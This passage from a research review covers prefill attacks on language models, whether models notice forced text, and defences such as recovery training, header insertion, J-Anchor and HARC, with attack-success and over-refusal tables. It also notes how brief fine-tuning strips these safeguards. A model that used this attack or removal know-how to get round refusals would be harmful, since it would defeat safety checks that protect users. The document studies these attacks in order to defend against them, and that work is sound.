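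Whether an opening was forced or the model wrote it, the model has no reliable record of authorship. It can treat the same forced word as its own when its earlier states make the word look expected. The model seems to detect a mismatch between the text and those states, which would often accompany a prefill but not always.

A harmful prefill after a harmful request should produce such a mismatch, because the state at the end of the header still predicts a refusal. The prefills that work best on small models should therefore conflict with those models' own predictions. Small models may be unable to compare the prefill with their earlier predictions, or may do so only when asked. Lindsey found the strongest effect in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and notes that Claude's training is meant to help it turn away from forced text that is out of character. The experiment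 also used isolated, out-of-place words, which are probably easier to disown than a fluent opening that follows from the request.

### Asking models about prefills

Several studies from 2026 test more directly whether models notice that someone has altered their text. The studies differ in how much information they give the model, which affects how to interpret a correct answer.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which claims that post-trained models recognise and react to their own generations, includes a test of this kind on Llama-3.1-70B. The model is told that there is a 50% chance researchers wrote the start of its response. It answers a question, looks for signs such as an abrupt change of style, and gives a verdict. It can do this by analysing the finished text, without access to any earlier prediction. Showing that it uses more than the text would require comparing its verdicts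 with those of another model reading the same transcript.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model after the response whether all the earlier assistant text was its own, and the model must answer immediately. Another model writes some of the planted text, with instructions to argue for a set position and make it sound like a natural, complete reply. This makes clumsy style a less useful clue, but a position the tested model would not normally take could still reveal that the text was planted.

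*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) alters a model's answer and observes whether the model reacts without being asked. This is designed to avoid a problem with direct questions. Hahami and colleagues found that models tend to answer yes when asked whether they detected something, whether or not there was anything to detect. If a model reported tampering in 60% of altered conversations and 50% of unaltered ones, only the ten-point difference would be evidence of detection. Earlier studies altered the reasoning before the answer rather than the answer itself, asked the model about the change, and found modest detection rates.

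Unprompted reactions are also more relevant to harmful prefills, where nobody asks the model about tampering. Asking may start an assessment that the model would not otherwise have made, just as inserting a header may start a new assessment of harm.

None of these tests measures whether a model registers harm. A model could correctly disown a harmless forced poem, and Claude 3.5 Haiku registered harm in text it had written itself. To separate noticing a prefill from registering harm, researchers would need openings that vary independently in how harmful they are and how likely the model was to write them. If noticing a prefill helps a model refuse, it should abandon unlikely openings more often than equally harmful likely ones. Autoregressive consistency alone gives no reason to expect this, since a model can continue an opening without detecting how unlikely it was.

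## Bringing refusal back in the middle of a response

Several defences make a model abandon a harmful answer that a prefill has started. They also work as experiments on the model's internal states. If a method restores refusal without changing the weights, the model already had the information it needed to refuse. Results from methods that retrain the model are harder to interpret, because the training may have added something the model lacked.

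### Training on recovery examples

The most direct remedy for shallow alignment is to train on the situation that ordinary safety training leaves out. Qi and colleagues built examples from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the harmful answer off after $k$ tokens and put the refusal straight after it, even where the result made no sense as prose. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

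$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The part weighted by $\alpha$ trains the model to write the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of a harmful response, but not to write those tokens itself. The other part trains it on harmless Alpaca instructions $x'$ and the original model's answers $y'$ to preserve ordinary behaviour. Training used 256 recovery examples, with $\alpha$ set to 0.2. Half the time $k$ was 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

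| Forced tokens | Attack success, original model | Attack success, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training reduced the model's general usefulness only slightly. On a test that compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Protection was much weaker against prefills longer than those in the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training. After 500 forced tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the request set, while the original model refused almost none. Yang and colleagues later ran a similar test, using a classifier to judge whether the new text was harmful. Attacks still succeeded 56% to 66% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 4% to 18% of the time on Qwen3.5-4B. The comparison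 doesn't explain why the two models differ so much.

Models trained to recover had more trouble stopping after longer prefills, even though a 500-token harmful answer contains more evidence of harm than a 50-token one. This suggests that the training did not simply teach them to stop when they detect harmful text in their own turn. It may have taught something closer to a habit of refusing within the first hundred tokens, or the existing text may make continuing more likely as it gets longer.

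It is also unclear whether the trained models respond to harm in the request or in the response. In every recovery example, a harmful request comes before the harmful text, so a model could learn to break off whenever the request is harmful, without assessing the response. A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. They attacked Gemma-2-9B with AutoDAN, which disguises the request and leaves the model to write the whole answer. The attack succeeded in 92% of cases before recovery training and 94% after it. Putting a harmful prefill after a harmless request would test the explanation directly.

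The 256 examples were probably too few to teach the model what counts as harmful. More likely, they connected refusal in the middle of a response to a harm signal that the model already had, either at the request or in the text.

### Inserting a new header

Any-Depth Alignment, the defence Zhang and colleagues built on their inserted headers, leaves the model's weights unchanged. At intervals during a response, it makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds a new assistant header to the copy.

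In the generating form, the model then writes up to 20 tokens after the new header. If they contain a refusal, the software ends the response and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the original response continues. In the probing form, a probe classifies the hidden state at a header token without the model writing anything in the copy, and the software stops the response if the probe detects harm. This check takes about 25 milliseconds whatever the response's length, because the software reuses stored computations. Running a separate guard model over a 10,000-token response takes nearly half a second.

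The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused, or the check stopped it, after a 500-token harmful prefill.

| Request set | No defence | Generating form | Probing form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 90.8% | 100% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 93.6% | 100% |

In Claude Sonnet 4, whose hidden states are not public, the generating form raised refusal to over 95% at the same depth.

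These results show that a long harmful prefill does not destroy a model's ability to refuse. Adding a few formatting tokens was usually enough to bring refusal back, with the same weights and all 500 harmful tokens still in context. But the new header can also attend to the original request, where the harmfulness signal is unchanged, so the model could be refusing the request again without having registered any harm in the response. Asking Gemma-2-9B whether its previous response was harmful worked slightly better than the generating form, at 95% to 99%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from prompting a new judgement.

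The probing form gives evidence about harm signals but not about refusal, because the software stops the response regardless of what the model would have written. In a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, inserting a header often failed to produce a refusal, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful cases. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-2 on harmful answers until its refusals largely disappeared, and the probe still detected about 90% of prefilled cases. A harm signal can evidently remain readable at the header after the model has become less likely to refuse.

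Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that these probes don't just detect the style of the GPT model that wrote their harmful training text. They had a modified Gemma 3 model write the 500-token prefills, and the published probe for Llama-3.1-8B still cut attack success to between 0 and 0.3%. This doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe responds to detailed instructions in general.

#### False alarms

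Zhang and colleagues report very few false alarms. On Gemma-2-9B, the probing form flagged 0.4% of the safe XSTest prompts and the generating form flagged 6.2%. These rates can be lower than the model's ordinary refusal rate of 14% because they count only responses that a check stopped.

Yang and colleagues instead used automatic judges to determine whether the final output was a refusal. Each cell below gives the share of safe XSTest prompts refused, first as judged by WildGuard (a safety classifier) and then by DeepSeek-V4-Flash (a general language model).

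| Model | No defence | Generating form | Probing form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% / 6.8% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% / 2.8% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 21.2% / 3.2% |

The judges roughly agree on the undefended models but disagree widely once header insertion is active. One possible reason is that the defence can cut off a helpful answer, and judges may differ on whether the remaining fragment is a refusal. Yang and colleagues also used a broader list of refusal phrases for the generating form on benign prompts than on harmful ones, which would have increased its false alarms. They had to train new probes for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, so those results may partly reflect how well the new probes worked. The generating form clearly causes some over-refusal,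 but the estimate for the probing form depends mostly on the judge.

### J-Anchor's correction rule

J-Anchor, from Yang and colleagues, changes the hidden states while the model processes the prefill and continues it, without interrupting the response. It uses the refusal and harmfulness directions described earlier and measures scores in standard deviations from the benign average. Each layer has one harmfulness direction but usually several refusal directions.

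1. **Reading at the header.** At the token that names the assistant's role, the method records the score $z_{a,i}$ for each refusal direction $i$ and the harmfulness score $z_{a,H}$. The prefill can't affect these scores.
2. **Gate.** At each of three chosen layers, it takes the larger of the harmfulness score and the leading refusal score. If the average of these three values is 0.75 or less, the method does nothing for the whole response.
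3. **Target.** Each refusal direction gets a target, $z_i^\star = \rho\,\max(z_{a,i},\, z_{a,H})$, where $\rho$ is 2 for Gemma 4 and 3 for the other models.
4. **Correction.** If the current score $z_{t,i}$ is below the target, the method adds enough of the direction $u_i$ to make up the difference:

$$\delta_i = \sigma_i\,\max(0,\; z_i^\star - z_{t,i}), \qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \lVert h_t\rVert \sum_i \delta_i u_i.$$

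Here $\sigma_i$ is the benign standard deviation, which converts the gap back into a cosine. The method makes these corrections in every available layer between 40% and 85% of the model's depth. At the forced tokens, it corrects any direction that has a positive target and a score below that target. At the free tokens, it corrects the direction only if the score has also fallen below its value at the header.

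Suppose there is one refusal direction, the header scores are 3.5 for refusal and 3.8 for harmfulness, and refusal has fallen to 0.7 by the last forced token. These are close to the averages in Llama-3.1-8B. With $\rho = 3$, the target is $3 \times 3.8 = 11.4$, which leaves a gap of 10.7. If benign cosines have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, then $\delta = 0.02 \times 10.7 = 0.214$. For a state of length 10, the method adds 2.14 units along the refusal direction. This raises the cosine from 0.064 to about 0.268, a score of 10.9. The score is slightly below the target because the addition also makes the state longer.

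At a free token in the same response, a refusal score of 3.4 would be pushed up by 8 standard deviations, while a score of 3.6 would get no correction because it is above the header's 3.5.

Yang and colleagues call this restoration, but the target in the example is more than three times the refusal score at the header. J-Anchor's success at these settings therefore shows that pushing the refusal signal well past its earlier strength, along the same directions, can overcome the prefill, but not that returning it to that strength would be enough.

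### J-Anchor's results and ablations

The main test used 500-token prefills on 572 requests from StrongREJECT, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each range below covers the three sets.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.0–90.4% | 0–2.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 90.6–94.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.0–91.7% | 0–1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8–90.7% | 1.0–11.5% |

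J-Anchor increased refusals of safe XSTest prompts most on Gemma 4, by 4 percentage points according to WildGuard and 6.4 according to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The refusal rates the two judges measured for the defended models differed by less than half a percentage point.

Because of its gate, J-Anchor depends on the model representing danger at the header. In a further test on Qwen3.5-4B, Yang and colleagues combined 500-token prefills with the multi-turn Crescendo attack. The gate opened in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful answer. It never opened in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer. J-Anchor should also offer little protection when a harmful prefill follows a harmless request, because the header scores would stay low.

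#### Random directions

A large change to the hidden states can stop a harmful answer just by disrupting the text. Kwon showed this by restoring refusal with states from benign prompts. To test for this effect, Yang and colleagues applied the same rule along random directions. The table gives attack success on StrongREJECT after 500 forced tokens.

| Directions used | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
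|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.4% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Random | 80.5% | 0.3% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Logit lens, same refusal words | 79.9% | 2.6% | 31.9% | 13.7% |
| Harmful minus benign average | 4.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 17.9% |
| J-Anchor | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.5% |

On Gemma 4, random directions worked as well as refusal directions, so J-Anchor's perfect score there is no evidence that the model needed its refusal signal restored. The classifier counts any text without harmful content as a failed attack, even if it is incoherent. On Llama, random directions barely helped, so the choice of direction clearly matters. The Qwen models are in between, with disruption perhaps accounting for a third or more of the effect.

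Even this comparison may favour J-Anchor, because the target for each random direction was based on that direction's own score at the header, which may have been smaller than the refusal score. Yang and colleagues describe the changes as matched in magnitude, but a control that copied the size of each correction exactly would be more convincing.

The difference between the average harmful and benign states did nearly as well as J-Anchor on three models, so the Jacobian lens is not essential to the result. This difference is computed at the header, where refusal and harmfulness usually occur together, so its success can't show which of them was needed to bring refusal back.

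#### Changing one part of the rule

Yang and colleagues also changed individual parts of J-Anchor. The ranges again cover the three request sets at 500 forced tokens.

| Version | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0–2.5% | 0–1.0% |
| Corrects forced tokens only | 5.0–12.8% | 7.0–18.2% |
| Corrects free tokens only | 2.0–8.2% | 1.0–4.8% |
| No harmfulness score in the target | 31.0–44.4% | 9.0–23.9% |
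| Same fixed target for every request | 0% | 0–1.3% |

J-Anchor stopped most attacks when it corrected only the free tokens, even after a prefill of 500 harmful tokens. An intervention can therefore stop a model well into a harmful answer without changing the states of the prefill. In Kwon's experiments, by contrast, adding the harm direction only after the opening did almost nothing. J-Anchor makes larger changes than Kwon did, repeats them in many layers and can continue for hundreds of tokens.

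Attacks may have succeeded more often without the harmfulness score just because removing it lowers the targets and so weakens the push, rather than because the model's recognition of harm helps to restore refusal. In the worked example, the target would fall only from 11.4 to 10.5. But the target for a weaker refusal direction with a header score of 0.5 would fall from 11.4 to 1.5, and a direction with a negative score would receive no correction.

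The fixed target helps to separate these explanations. It doesn't depend on how harmful a particular request appears, yet it stopped attacks as well as the full method did, so a large enough correction seems sufficient once the gate has opened. Individual targets matter more for benign requests. With the fixed target, refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 7.6% to 19.2% on Llama and from 6.4% to 42.0% on Qwen3.5. Without the gate, the method cut accuracy on a set of maths problems from 55% to 23% on Llama and from 87% to 43% on Qwen3.5, so the corrections can seriously damage ordinary answers.

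### Training harmfulness and refusal together

HARC, the training method of Chua and colleagues, tries to make the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together. It measures $p_{\text{harm}}$, the cosine between the state at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$, the cosine between the state at the end of the header and the refusal direction. For harmful requests the loss is

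$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad m = 0.5.$$

The loss is zero only when both cosines reach 0.5. For harmless requests, it instead penalises any cosine above zero. HARC applies the same losses to the average state over the first 32 response tokens, with separate directions for that position. Training also includes ordinary refusals and a strong penalty for changing the model's answers to benign requests.

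The formula raises the two cosines separately on the same requests and has no term linking them, so a model could satisfy it without its harm signal affecting whether it refuses. Chua and colleagues found that the two directions became more similar after training, but one would also expect this from training both signals on the same examples.

On four attacks that change the request, HARC reduced the average harm score from 43.0% to 9.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. The score is a judge's average rating of how harmful the answers were, rescaled to run from 0 to 100%. HARC also reduced refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% for Qwen.

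The added losses account for part of this improvement. On three of the attacks, Llama's average score was 23.3% after the same training without these losses. It was 12.0% with only the losses at the request and header, 11.3% with only those in the response, and 12.0% with both. On Qwen, the losses at the request and header worked better alone (14.7%) than combined with those in the response (17.3%). There is therefore only weak evidence that training must cover both positions to reduce harmful output.

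HARC did little against CodeAttack, which disguises a request as code. The score fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama. Training on other harmful requests probably didn't carry over to requests whose states resemble those of benign ones. Chua and colleagues instead say that the loss provides almost no gradient when a state is nearly perpendicular to the directions, but the gradient of a cosine $p$ with respect to the state has length $\sqrt{1-p^2}/\lVert h\rVert$, which is largest when $p=0$.

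HARC has no published results under a prefill. The response losses might help, since they apply to the response, which is where the prefill is. But the training data paired harmful requests with refusals as the text to imitate. If the response losses used those same refusals, training never covered the states that a harmful opening produces.

### Writing the decision in the text

*ShallowDefend* keeps the safety decision near the start of the response but makes it explicit. The model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a label such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. In one version of the training, the reward depends only on whether the label is right for the conversation and whether a reply follows. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the average rate of unsafe replies to multi-turn attacks from 40% to 10%, but refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 10% to 20%.

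To test how the written decision affects the reply, the researchers replaced the assessment and label in 104 attack conversations. When they forced REFUSE, even models without the new training always gave safe replies. When they forced COMPLY, those models usually gave harmful replies, but the trained models mostly stayed safe, so training had changed more than the choice of label.

They then forced REFUSE and followed it with the first $k$ tokens of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a few harmful tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model resisted short prefills well but gradually lost its protection as the prefills grew longer. Training made Qwen3-8B only slightly more resistant.

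The safety decision is clearly overridden here, since the models continue the harmful reply even though the word REFUSE is still in the text, where every later token can attend to it. A harm signal in the hidden states would presumably be no harder to override than this explicit decision. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers supplied the decision, and the model might respond differently to one it had reached itself. *ShallowDefend* excludes attackers who can write in the model's turn from its threat model.

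### The methods compared

All prefill results in this table come from Yang and colleagues, who tested each method with 500 forced tokens on the same 572 requests. The ranges cover the three request sets. HARC and *ShallowDefend* were tested with different attacks and judges, so their rows can't be ranked against the others. The last column gives the undefended model's refusal rate in brackets.

| Method | Model | Test | Harmful output, undefended | Harmful output, defended | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
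|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Llama-3.1-8B | prefill | 88–90% | 56–66% | 10.0% (7.6%) |
| Recovery examples | Qwen3.5-4B | prefill | 83–92% | 4–18% | 9.2% (6.0%) |
| New header, generating | Llama-3.1-8B | prefill | 88–90% | 3–15% | 40.8% (7.6%) |
| New header, generating | Qwen3.5-4B | prefill | 83–92% | 0% | 48.0% (6.0%) |
| New header, probing | Llama-3.1-8B | prefill | 88–90% | 0–0.3% | 8.4% (7.6%) |
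| New header, probing | Qwen3.5-4B | prefill | 83–92% | 1–5% | 40.8% (6.0%) |
| J-Anchor | Llama-3.1-8B | prefill | 88–90% | 0–2.5% | 7.6% (7.6%) |
| J-Anchor | Qwen3.5-4B | prefill | 83–92% | 0–1% | 6.4% (6.0%) |
| Circuit breakers | Llama-3.1-8B | prefill | 88–90% | 0–3.2% | 8.8% (7.6%) |
| Circuit breakers | Qwen3.5-4B | prefill | 83–92% | 0.6–4.2% | 9.2% (6.0%) |
| HARC | Llama-3.1-8B | four attacks on the request, JailbreakBench | 43% (harm score) | 9% (harm score) | 3.5% (10.9%) |
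| ShallowDefend | Llama-3.1-8B | five multi-turn test sets | 40% | 10% | 20.4% (10.0%) |

The XSTest prompts had no prefill, so these figures don't show how often the defences would interrupt a legitimate prefilled answer on a sensitive subject.

The methods also differ in how easy they are to remove. Header insertion and J-Anchor run in the software around the model, so a person who downloads the weights can leave them out. Recovery training and HARC change the weights, but further training can undo them. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma-2 model on harmless instructions for 50 steps, and its refusal rate after 100 forced tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Chua and colleagues report that training on about 160 harmful examples is enough to break HARC.
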